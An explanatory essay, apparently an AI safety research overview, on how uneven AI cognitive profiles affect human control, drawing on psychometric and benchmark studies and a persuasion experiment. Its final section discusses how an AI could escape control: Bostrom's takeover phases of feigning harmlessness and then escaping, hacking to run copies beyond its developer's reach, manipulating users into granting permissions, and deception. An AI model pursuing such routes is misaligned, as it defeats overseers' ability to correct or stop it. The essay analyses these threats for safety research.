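# How differences between AI and human cognitive profiles affect controllability

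## What is a cognitive profile, and what makes an AI controllable?

An AI system's cognitive profile is its pattern of strengths and weaknesses across abilities such as mathematics, memory, perception and dealing with people, compared with human performance on the same tasks. Controllability is how well people can predict, check, correct and stop the system, including when it would act against them. AI safety researchers ask how the profile affects controllability because current AI systems have profiles that are very rare in people. They solve problems that most adults can't, but fail at some tasks that most adults find easy.

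Suppose two systems take the same three tests, in mathematics, perception and dealing with people. The results are in human standard deviations, so 0 is the human average and about two thirds of people fall between −1 and +1. The even system scores 0 on all three tests. The uneven system scores +2 in mathematics, better than roughly 98 people in 100, and −1 in both perception and dealing with people, worse than about 84 in 100. Their averages are the same, but they pose different control problems. The even system has no ability that its overseers lack, and they have spent their lives around minds with roughly that spread of talents. But it can do whatever an ordinary person can do, including lying to colleagues and persuading them. The uneven system would lie badly and often misread what is in front of it, though most of its overseers could not follow its mathematics.

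### Why human abilities go together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on the others. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold. According to figures cited in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), a single statistical factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in scores. Spearman named this factor *g*, for general intelligence.

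Some of these correlations are quite weak. Niileksela, Hajovsky and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations*, report an earlier meta-analysis of children and adolescents in which mathematics correlated with language, spatial ability, working memory and nonverbal IQ mostly at between 0.25 and 0.50. The meta-analysis *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?* found generally weaker correlations, of 0.17 to 0.30, between social, emotional and personal intelligence and "thing-centered" abilities such as visuospatial processing. At a correlation of 0.30, people who are two standard deviations above average in one ability are, on average, 0.6 standard deviations above average in the other. Many people will therefore be very good with things and poor with people, but strength in one still makes strength in the other somewhat more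 likely. Psychologists disagree about how weak the link is. Navarro, Goring and Conway (2021), in *The Relationship between Theory of Mind and Intelligence*, start from earlier models in which general intelligence accounts for most of the differences between people in theory of mind, the ability to understand that another person's beliefs and wishes may differ from one's own.

Why the abilities correlate at all is also unsettled. van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, set out three explanations and think that all of them may play a part:

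- A single underlying capacity feeds every test. A century of research has produced no agreement on what this capacity would be.
- Any two tests draw on some of the same basic processes, so their scores overlap.
- Abilities help one another grow during development, as when a child's language supports reasoning and reasoning supports language.

Some direct evidence supports the idea of mutual growth. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* followed 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those with better reasoning gained more vocabulary. Neither of the two rival accounts in the study predicts this coupling.

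All three explanations depend on how human brains work or how children grow up, so none of them has to hold for a machine. A developer can train a system on mathematics for months and give it almost no training on faces or rooms. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that solving IQ-test puzzles correlates, at best, with one type of cognitive capacity in one species, so we can't infer a machine's other abilities from a high score. They call the typical human pattern "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to remain "strange", combining superhuman skill with errors that few people would make.

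One finding seems to count against them. Test scores also correlate across AI models, and more strongly than across people. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance, and Krakauer, who analysed 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, found 90 per cent on a core set of five tests. There is some reason to doubt these figures. Krakauer's core tests cover knowledge, mathematics, science and code, but not perception or dealing with people, and according to the 2023 study, its own narrow range of tests may have inflated the result. Later models also beat earlier ones at nearly everything, which alone produces a correlation. In Krakauer's data, the factor also weakens over time, from 92 per cent of the variance among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent after September 2024, when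 models trained to reason at length arrived, though the later figure is based on only four models.

Even a perfect correlation would not settle the question, because it only describes how models compare with one another. If each new model improves in both mathematics and perception, the two sets of scores will correlate, even if every model is far better than people at mathematics and far worse at perception. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) explain in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* that *g* is a feature of a population and does not measure how general any individual is. To learn the shape of one system's abilities, researchers have to compare that system's test results with people's.

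### Measuring a profile

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a way to measure an AI system's cognitive profile. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that matches the full breadth of human cognitive ability.) The paper divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation of outputs such as speech and movement, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these. Evaluators test the system on tasks for each faculty, which they keep private so that the answers cannot have leaked into its training. They give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a demographically representative sample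 of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each faculty, they then calculate the percentage of those adults the system outperforms. The profile consists of these ten percentages and their margins of uncertainty.

Much of this remains a plan. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing tests of social cognition, metacognition, attention and learning. The imagined pair of systems would therefore get fairly reliable scores in mathematics but less reliable ones in dealing with people, although the latter may matter more to whoever has to control them. An earlier scheme, *A Definition of AGI* (2025), adapts established human test batteries to ten cognitive domains. Applied to the models of the time, it produced a profile that the paper also calls "jagged", with the worst deficits in long-term memory storage.

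The word "jagged" needs a reference point, since people are uneven as well. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, another Google DeepMind paper, take the typical human pattern as that reference. Jaggedness is then how far a system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses departs from the usual human one, and a system with the same peaks and valleys as people counts as smooth, whatever its level. For each task they compute a z-score:

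z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the system's score, μ the human average and σ the human standard deviation. They then clip z at a limit C, for example 3, so that anything above +3 counts as +3 and anything below −3 as −3. Without the limit, a single task at which a machine is thousands of times better than people would swamp all the others. The clipped z-scores, side by side, form the jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index J is their standard deviation:

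J = √[ ((z₁ − m)² + (z₂ − m)² + … + (z_N − m)²) / N ]

where m is the mean of the N clipped scores. J runs from 0, for a system equally far above or below people on every task, up to C.

Morris and colleagues work through the calculation for two Google models on two tests. The mathematics test is the AIME, an American competition of fifteen questions, on which their human reference group averages 6.24 correct answers with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so z = (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. The visual reasoning test is ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few coloured grids. People average 64.2 per cent with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41 per cent, which gives a z-score of −1.02. The mean of the two z-scores is 0.49, and each is about 1.5 from the mean, so J is 1.50. With only two tasks, J is always half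 the distance between the z-scores.

| System | Mathematics (z) | Visual reasoning (z) | Mean | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the two scores swapped (hypothetical) | −1.02 | 1.99 | 0.49 | 1.50 |

Gemini 3 Pro is smoother than its predecessor by this measure because its visual reasoning improved much more than its mathematics. It also scored higher on both tests. Its weaker score rose from −1.02 to 0.47. This rise in the capability floor, the level a system reaches even in its weaker abilities, may matter more for control than the fall in J.

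The main limit of the index is that J doesn't measure whether a system's strong abilities are dangerous. Swapping the two scores in the hypothetical last row of the table leaves J unchanged. Likewise, the uneven system in the opening example would still have a J of 1.41 if its scores for mathematics and for dealing with people were exchanged. But it would then be poor at mathematics and better than 98 people in 100 at reading and influencing others. Its overseers would now have to worry about social manipulation, in which the system uses its knowledge of how they think to get them to act as it wants. A low J doesn't mean a system is harmless either. A system that stood three standard deviations above people at everything would have a J of 0, the same as the even system.

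J also depends on which tests and people are chosen. In the worked example, the mathematics baseline is experts and the visual baseline is average adults. Against average adults, the mathematics score would probably reach the limit of 3, and J for Gemini 2.5 Pro would be about 2.0 instead of 1.50. Similarly, a system with one mathematics test at +2 and one perception test at −1 has a J of 1.5. Adding four more mathematics tests with the same result lowers J to 1.12, although the system has not changed. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues raised this kind of objection in 2021 to using variance across tasks as a measure of generality. In their example, two agents have the same average score, 0.625. One scores moderately on all six tasks but fails completely on one kind of problem scattered through them. The other fails two tasks completely, but it is reliable on easy problems and fails only on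 hard ones. Variance across tasks makes the first agent look more general. The researchers instead define generality as solving the whole range of tasks up to a given difficulty.

Morris and colleagues use their two tasks only to illustrate the method and leave measuring real systems to later research. Of their two tools, the profile is more useful for questions of control because it shows which ability each score measures.

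### Four parts of controllability

Controllability also needs taking apart, because a system can be easy to control in one respect and hard in another. It has four parts here:

- People can predict what the system will do, including where it will fail.
- People can check its output and its actions, and tell good work from bad.
- People can correct it, by changing its behaviour, taking away its permissions or stopping it, and can do so in time.
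- The system cannot resist correction, or does not.

This is a working division, and others are possible. The first three parts closely resemble ideas in the literature on "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes this control as combining human understanding, effective intervention and responsibility that investigators can trace to a person, and notes that the concept still has no universally accepted definition. The fourth part is included because an AI might work against the people who try to correct it, a possibility that hardly arises with a steam engine or an autopilot.

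An AI can easily have some parts of controllability without the others. Its formal reasoning, in which each step follows explicit rules, as in mathematics and code, may be impossible to predict but still possible to check line by line. Another system may make only obvious mistakes but act so fast that people correct them too late.

A system that does not resist control may still be able to. Its cognitive profile is evidence about whether it can, because resisting takes certain abilities. A system with those abilities may or may not use them to resist, depending on what it tends to do when it has the chance. Burnell and colleagues call such tendencies propensities, and they include willingness to take risks and agreement with human values. Burnell and colleagues leave propensities out of the cognitive profile and treat them as something to measure separately.

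Alignment concerns what a system is trying to do and whether people want that from it, while controllability concerns what people can do about the system, whatever its aims. A system with thoroughly bad aims is misaligned but, so far, under control if it can act only through a reviewer who understands every request and can refuse it. A system that nobody can stop is aligned if its aims happen to match what its makers want, but they have no remedy if they turn out to be wrong about those aims. The two properties overlap in the requirement that a system not resist correction, since a system that welcomes correction is easier to control than one that merely lacks the means to prevent it. A cognitive profile bears much more directly on control than on alignment, because a test of mathematics or perception gives no direct evidence of a system's aims.

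### Two opposed claims

Morris and colleagues put forward two claims about what an uneven profile does to risk, and the claims point in opposite directions.

On one view, a very jagged system poses less risk than a smooth one of loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system. The jagged system may be a specialist without the broad competence to carry out a complicated plan across several domains by itself. It would still need people to fill its gaps, and they can watch what it is doing. Morris and colleagues add that catastrophic actions rarely rest on a single skill. Planning a biological attack or working through a cyber exploit takes reasoning, coding and knowledge of the field together. If a model's weakest abilities improve and its profile becomes more even, that may be a sign that it is acquiring this combination.

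The other claim is that a system that is very capable at coding or scientific reasoning but has little awareness of context is dangerous because of that mismatch. They call this the "Golem Problem", after the clay figure in Jewish legend that carries out its orders without judgement. Such a system might pursue a narrow objective very effectively but fail to anticipate consequences that a person with ordinary common sense would have foreseen.

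Both claims could be true, since the reassuring one is about a system breaking free of control and the golem claim is about accidents and misuse. They also rest on different parts of controllability, because dependence on people limits what a system can do to resist, while missing common sense makes it harder to predict. Each claim applies only to some weaknesses. A weakness keeps a system dependent only if its plans require the missing ability and it can't work around the gap, and a weakness in reading diagrams, for example, need not make a system a golem. Morris and colleagues do not measure either effect, but they call for empirical research on how jaggedness relates to real-world risk.

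## How do the abilities of today's AI systems differ from ours?

The leading AI systems of 2026 are language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and, increasingly, from images and sound. Compared with people, they are strongest in language, factual knowledge, mathematics and code. Their clearest weaknesses are in working out how objects are arranged in space and in retaining what they learn. The best evidence on persuasion contradicts many people's view of AI as a brilliant reasoner with no feel for other minds.

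### Profiles from psychologists' tests

In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) adapted eleven subtests of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the IQ test that clinicians use most, for six language models from 2023 and 2024. Clinical psychologists marked the answers. The test scores several groups of abilities separately, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 145, better than 99.9 per cent of people, on verbal comprehension, which covers vocabulary, general knowledge and explaining what two things have in common. Several models reached the maximum of 150 on working memory, the ability to hold a string of digits in mind and rearrange it.

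Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse than 99 people in 100 on perceptual reasoning, which was tested with tasks such as completing patterns, fitting shapes together and spotting what is missing from a picture. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81, at about the tenth percentile, and its verbal and perceptual scores were more than four standard deviations apart.

*A Definition of AGI* covers more abilities, including hearing, speed and long-term memory. It awards up to 10 points for each of ten abilities, and a total of 100 represents a well-educated adult proficient in all of them.

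| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The two batteries give different results for working memory. The older models scored at the ceiling of the Wechsler test, while GPT-5 scores only 4 out of 10 in *A Definition of AGI*. The results differ because the Wechsler subtests use digits, letters and sums, while *A Definition of AGI* also tests memory for sounds, images and long videos. GPT-5 gets full marks on the text part.

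Because the points stop at the level of a proficient adult, they can't show how far a system has surpassed people. This matters in mathematics, where Morris and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro averaged 14.25 correct answers out of 15 on the AIME competition. Newer models can improve on that by less than one question, so the test is of little use for comparing them.

A total can also hide a crippling weakness. *A Definition of AGI* gives the example of a system that scores 90 overall but 0 for storing memories, which would in effect have amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) addresses this by varying an exponent, p, in the formula for the average. The usual formula of this kind is:

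M = [ (x₁^p + x₂^p + … + x_n^p) / n ]^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57. Lowering p gives the weak abilities more influence. At p = 0.5, GPT-5 gets 49, and as p approaches 0 its result falls to 0, because it scored 0 on one of the ten abilities. The choice of p depends on how far strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

None of this gives an up-to-date profile. In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Most of the evidence on newer models comes from tests of single abilities, and many of these tests have no comparable human sample.

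### The same problem in words and in pictures

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also wrote a harder battery of nine subtests and 428 questions. Two subtests pose the same algebra problems about balanced scales, one in plain English and the other in pictures. Each problem gives up to four balanced scales, which fix the relative weights of various shapes, and the model has to choose the shapes that would balance a final scale. There are more unknown weights than equations, so substituting one value after another isn't enough.

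Successive Gemini models came close to mastering the text version, while their scores on the picture version rose much more slowly. The mathematics is identical in both, so the models evidently had the necessary reasoning but could not apply it reliably to what they saw. *Species of Mind* (2025), a preprint that tested four models on tasks from child development research, found a similar gap. All four had perfect scores on language, and ChatGPT and Gemini matched or exceeded university-level performance in mathematics. But all four did poorly on visual and spatial tasks presented as children see them, and did better when the researchers presented the patterns in a way that allowed step-by-step analysis.

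Today's models are also weak at counting objects. *Spatial-IQ* (2026) asks models how many objects are in a group, how many layers and columns they form, and which objects support which. Its multiple-choice scores are adjusted so that guessing would score 0. On counting objects with five answer options, versions of Claude, Qwen, GPT and Gemini all scored between −0.006 and 0.009. With three options, they scored between 0.079 and 0.237. They did much better at counting layers, where the best model, Qwen, was right 77 per cent of the time without being given any options.

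"Perception" covers several abilities, and models are worse at some than at others. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) analyzed many models' scores on tests meant for AI that works in the physical world. It found almost no correlation (0.002) between a test of spatial reasoning in video and a test of comparing several images. Among models of equal general capability, the correlation was −0.36, so those that were better at one tended to be worse at the other. A good score on one visual test is therefore weak evidence that a model will see well in a different setting.

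### Unfamiliar games and lasting memory

People are good at working out new situations as they go. ARC-AGI-3 tests this ability with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. People do not struggle with these games, but AI systems did until recently. According to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a September 2026 commentary by the consultancy Forrester, leading models were scoring about 1 per cent before OpenAI's newest flagship, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7 per cent.

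Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on the test with a different harness, the software around a model that shows it the state of the game, stores its notes and carries out its moves. The lower score came from the harness of ARC Prize, which runs the test, and the higher one from an OpenAI harness that improved the model's memory. The 37-point difference is due to the harness, so it doesn't measure progress over time.

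The right score to use depends on the question. Burnell and colleagues say that crediting a model with what its harness adds is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, because that is what people will use. For questions of control, I would put more weight on the higher score, since it better reflects what the system can do when well equipped. Comparisons between models are fairer when the models share a common harness.

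Astra also wrote its own Python libraries while playing. This suggests it solved the games partly by turning them into programming problems, using a strong ability in place of a weaker one, so a score near 100 per cent doesn't show that it handles an unfamiliar scene as a person would. Scores alone rarely show how a model reached its answers. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* compared the recorded reasoning of two earlier models with a written strategy for each game, and a person checked the results. The two models shared some failures but not others.

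The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, an older test of adaptation, shows how much the form of a test can matter. The player sorts cards by an unstated rule that changes without warning. Some mistakes are unavoidable, since a wrong answer is the only sign that the rule has changed. *A Definition of AGI* gives GPT-5 no points for adaptation, which it illustrates with this test. But in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), GPT-5 sorted 84 per cent of the cards correctly in an easy text version and worked out six rules in a row.

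Forrester adds that Astra lost what it had learned in a game when the run ended. The zeros for long-term memory storage in the table reflect this weakness. A language model can work with a great deal of text at once. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues test models with sequences of up to 1,600 items, while the Wechsler test stops at eight or nine. But once the text is gone, the model has learned nothing from it. People, by contrast, can hold only a few items in mind at once but remember some of what happened last week.

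Developers work around the gap by giving models very long texts to read or a database to search. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions" and argues that long texts won't suffice for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Small errors also add up over long tasks. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time and never notices its mistakes will complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. GPT-5 scored zero for avoiding invented facts, so errors were a serious problem in 2025. Better memory and self-checking would both reduce the problem, even if the underlying reasoning didn't improve.

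### Persuading people

Early AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average, and a 2021 debating machine could not match professional debaters, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recount in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). They compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with much stronger human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a human or an AI persuader, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

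The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement, compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
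| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their persuasive effect rose to 9.7 points, an improvement small enough to be due to chance, and the AI's was still 4.1 points larger. No individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

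The AI's lead over the coached debaters seems to come from how much text it could produce, and how quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead vanished. They had instructed the models to argue with information because this was the most effective strategy in earlier experiments, where persuasion was linked to the number of claims that a reader could check. Across the groups in the first two of the new experiments, the average number of such claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasive effect. Accurate claims alone accounted for 75 per cent, and participants were hardly more likely to feel deceived by persuaders who got more facts wrong.

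This skill is narrower than the headline result suggests. Winning by packing about 37 checkable claims into a conversation takes wide knowledge and fluent prose, but not much insight into the other person. When slowed to human speed, the AI drew with the coached debaters but still made more claims than they did, about 12, so even the draw may owe more to information than to insight. However, a system that was bad with people probably wouldn't have matched them.

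Getting people to act is a harder test, and earlier research had found that information-dense conversations were less effective at prompting action. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The model had instructions to explain what a donation achieves. It raised donations by 21.3 pence per person over the control group, while the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. Participants also rated the model as more empathetic than the canvassers.

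When the researchers contacted participants five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They also found no detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers talking by text to strangers, so a trusted colleague or a negotiator meeting someone in person might do better against an AI. The models were also instructed to persuade, so the results don't show how often they would try to do so unprompted.

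Even with those limits, current language models don't fit the description of a strong reasoner with weak social skills. *A Definition of AGI* also gives GPT-5 full marks for theory of mind, where it gave GPT-4 none. The remaining social weakness may lie in longer relationships. Forrester notes that today's models don't adapt to a person's preferences over months or build up shared context as a colleague would, which is at least partly the memory problem again. Specialised systems fit the description better. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, far exceeds unaided humans at that one task, but it learned from data about proteins and can't hold a conversation. Chess engines are similar. Arguments that machines would be safe because they lack social skills apply much more naturally to systems like these than to ChatGPT or Claude.

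### Where the unevenness comes from

Language models learn most readily what people have written down. Their training text includes encyclopaedias, textbooks and code, as well as novels, sales pitches and political arguments, so it is unsurprising that they are good at persuading readers. People write far less about how to tell which of two boxes is in front, because they can do it without an explanation.

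In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec described what is now called Moravec's paradox: tasks people find intellectually demanding can take a computer relatively little work, while seeing and moving take a great deal. He argued that perception and movement feel effortless to us because evolution has refined them over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. This explanation fits the results on vision well but fits persuasion less well. Reading and influencing others is also an old skill, so by Moravec's reasoning it should be difficult for machines, but language models seem to have acquired it more easily by learning from the written record.

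A third cause is how developers train models that have already learned from text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. This is easiest where a computer can score the answer, by comparing it with a known solution in mathematics or by running tests on code. Morris and colleagues suggest that such training may make models' abilities more uneven, and that broader data in the earlier stage may make them less so, but they have not tested either idea. Automatic scoring can't fully explain the unevenness, because counting objects in a picture also has a single right answer that a computer could check.

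Galatzer-Levy and colleagues offer two explanations for the visual weakness. Current designs may be unable to build an internal map of a scene that the model can consult, or the training data may contain too few useful images. Their results can't distinguish between the two. The difference matters because more data could fix the second problem within a generation or two of models, but the first would need a new design.

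### Are the gaps closing?

Some gaps have already closed. Morris and colleagues recall that GPT-3, in 2020, could handle complex language tasks but was unreliable at simple arithmetic. Five years later, *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 full marks in every branch of mathematics it covered, from arithmetic to calculus. Gemini's score on the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 rose 34 points in a single generation, from below the human average to above it. The jump on ARC-AGI-3 was larger and took only months.

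Spatial vision is improving more slowly. Across all nine subtests used by Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro's odds of answering correctly were more than 50 times those of Gemini 1.5 Flash. If the older model had an even chance of answering a question correctly, the newer one would get it wrong only about once in 50 attempts. But performance hardly changed on pictures with an essential part missing, and OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.4 showed a similarly uneven pattern in visual reasoning.

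People who expect the gaps to close can point out that scores on different tests tend to rise together. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single factor accounts for 79.4 per cent of the variation in scores among recent leading models, and that no second factor was stronger than random data would produce. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. The leading score was 153.1 in November 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro) and 162.5 in June 2026 (Claude Fable 5), compared with 126.2 for GPT-4 in 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that one number per model predicts its scores on individual tests well.

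According to the same paper, one number can't describe a model fully. It cites an analysis that found a second pattern, strong coding with poor vision and mathematics, which its author named "Claudiness" because it was common in Claude models. In tests for physical AI, general capability explains only about half of the agreement between benchmarks. Krakauer found almost no correlation (0.04) between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge, though his samples are small. He adds that scores might rise together without any shared ability, because developers train on overlapping text from the internet and work to improve their results on the same well-known tests.

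Others expect the unevenness to last. Morris and colleagues describe it as a structural property of current designs and of the way developers scale them up, and Galatzer-Levy and colleagues doubt that scaling alone will produce a balanced system. The unevenness could last even if the weak abilities improve rapidly. Suppose a system improves from +2 to +5 in mathematics and from −1 to +0.5 in spatial vision, in human standard deviations. It would no longer be worse than the average person at either, but the gap between its two abilities would have grown from 3 to 4.5. The jaggedness index would nonetheless fall from 1.5 to 1.25, because it caps scores at +3.

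I think that is the most likely course for the next few years, given how fast AI systems have improved at mathematics and coding. It would matter for control, because a system that relies on people to make up for its poor vision could stop relying on them once its vision was adequate, even if it wasn't superhuman.

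## Which abilities would an AI need to escape human control?

Researchers have made several lists of the abilities an AI would need to escape human control, but nobody knows which combination would be enough. Whether an AI that is very good at some things and poor at others could escape depends largely on whether its strengths can make up for its weaknesses.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the best-known list in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes six abilities he calls "cognitive superpowers". The table follows *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the book's chapter on them, and shows how each would help an AI that aimed to take over the world.

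| Superpower | Use to the AI |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping control, winning support, getting people to act as it wants |
| Hacking | Escaping control, stealing hardware, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
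| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover |

Social manipulation and hacking both appear as ways of escaping control. An AI might need only one of them, so a very good hacker might escape even if it were very poor at manipulating people. The other four abilities matter more for preparing an escape and for what comes after it.

Bostrom uses "superpower" to mean an ability that substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. A program that could outdo any single human hacker would not qualify if the world's security experts could together keep it out. This high bar suits his subject, an AI taking over the world. Escaping from one company requires far less ability, since the system only has to get past that company's defences and then evade anyone who searches for it.

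Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases. Researchers first build a "seed AI" that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself. Next, the AI does most of the work of improving itself and perhaps acquires whichever superpowers it lacked. It then makes long-term plans in secret while pretending to be harmless, and escapes if it has to. Finally, it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition. In this scenario, an uneven cognitive profile offers protection only early on, because the AI may have filled its gaps by the time it tries to escape.

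Bostrom also thinks that an agent with certain sets of abilities could gain enormous power even if it were strong in only a few narrow areas. But his claim is about a patient, internally united agent with no opponents. People trying to stop an AI would look for its weaknesses.

### How one ability could supply another

The second phase of the scenario depends on converting abilities, which means using a strong ability to obtain, build or replace one the system lacks. GPT-6 Astra did something similar on a small scale when it turned unfamiliar games into programming problems.

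An AI with almost any goal might have a reason to acquire whichever of Bostrom's six superpowers it lacked. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, points out that these superpowers closely match his "instrumental values", the things an AI would find useful whatever its final goal. For example, intelligence amplification is the ability to get cognitive enhancement, and technology research is the ability to get better technology.

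The reading group's guide gives the example of a system that is excellent at AI research and coding but poor with people, and has no money or machines of its own. It might begin by training a new version of itself with better social skills. This plan could fail in several ways. Training needs a lot of computing power, which the developer controls and can monitor. It also needs a way to measure success. A computer can check a proof or run a program, but testing whether a message would persuade someone takes real people or a good simulation of them. The new version also might not share the old one's aims, so the system would face the same alignment problem as its developers.

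The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give another reason for doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Much of what organisations know is unwritten, and learning by trial and error is slow where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed people at chess after only hours of playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. This obstacle has proved small for persuading strangers by text, but it is probably larger for knowing whom to approach in a particular company and what they would believe.

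Hacking could supply resources more directly. A system that can break into computers might steal money or computing time, and run copies of itself where its developer can't reach them. But the computers' owners may notice and switch them off. The system could try to rent cloud computing instead, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international group of experts, models could not reliably pass the required identity checks. On tests of the skills needed for self-replication, models did well at obtaining computing power but less consistently at other tasks. Those results come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are now old, so the results probably understate what current models can do.

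With money, a system could pay people to do whatever it can't do itself, including physical work. It might still depend on people, though, and a large fortune would attract attention. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one participant worried about a trading AI that gathered a large share of the world's wealth and used it to fund research into more general AI. Another replied that the world would shut its stock markets before letting a single trader become so dominant. The reply is convincing for trillions of dollars but less so for a few million, which might be enough for an AI that only wanted to rent computers and hire some help.

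A system that was good at influencing people could get researchers to improve its weak abilities or users to give it more access. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, warn that future systems may manipulate poorly informed users into granting them additional resources and permissions. The system can try many people, and may need only one to agree. If each of 50 people has a 5 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. However, if each person also has a 5 per cent chance of reporting the approach, again independently, the chance that at least one reports it is also about 92 per cent.

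Finally, an AI could convert research ability into physical power by developing new technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates with a simple model that a thousandfold increase in research effort would produce more than a century's worth of technological progress in ten years. It raises the required increase to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and limited capital. It projects that AI research capability would grow at least ten-billion-fold in the ten years after AI matches human researchers, a million times the required increase.

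The weak point is the tenfold allowance for experiments and capital, because it assumes that extra thinking can substitute for them. Better thinking can reduce the number of experiments needed, because researchers can pick the most informative ones. But if a factory takes two years to build no matter how many researchers plan it, even ten billion times as much thinking won't speed it up. The amount of extra thinking then matters much less than whether research ability can replace physical work at all.

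### The lists in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists ten "control-undermining capabilities" that could, in certain combinations, let an AI undermine human control. The 2026 edition lists seven.

| Capability | Meaning | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent capabilities | Acting independently, making and carrying out plans, delegating, using tools | Yes | Yes |
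| Deception | Systematically producing false beliefs in others | Yes | Yes |
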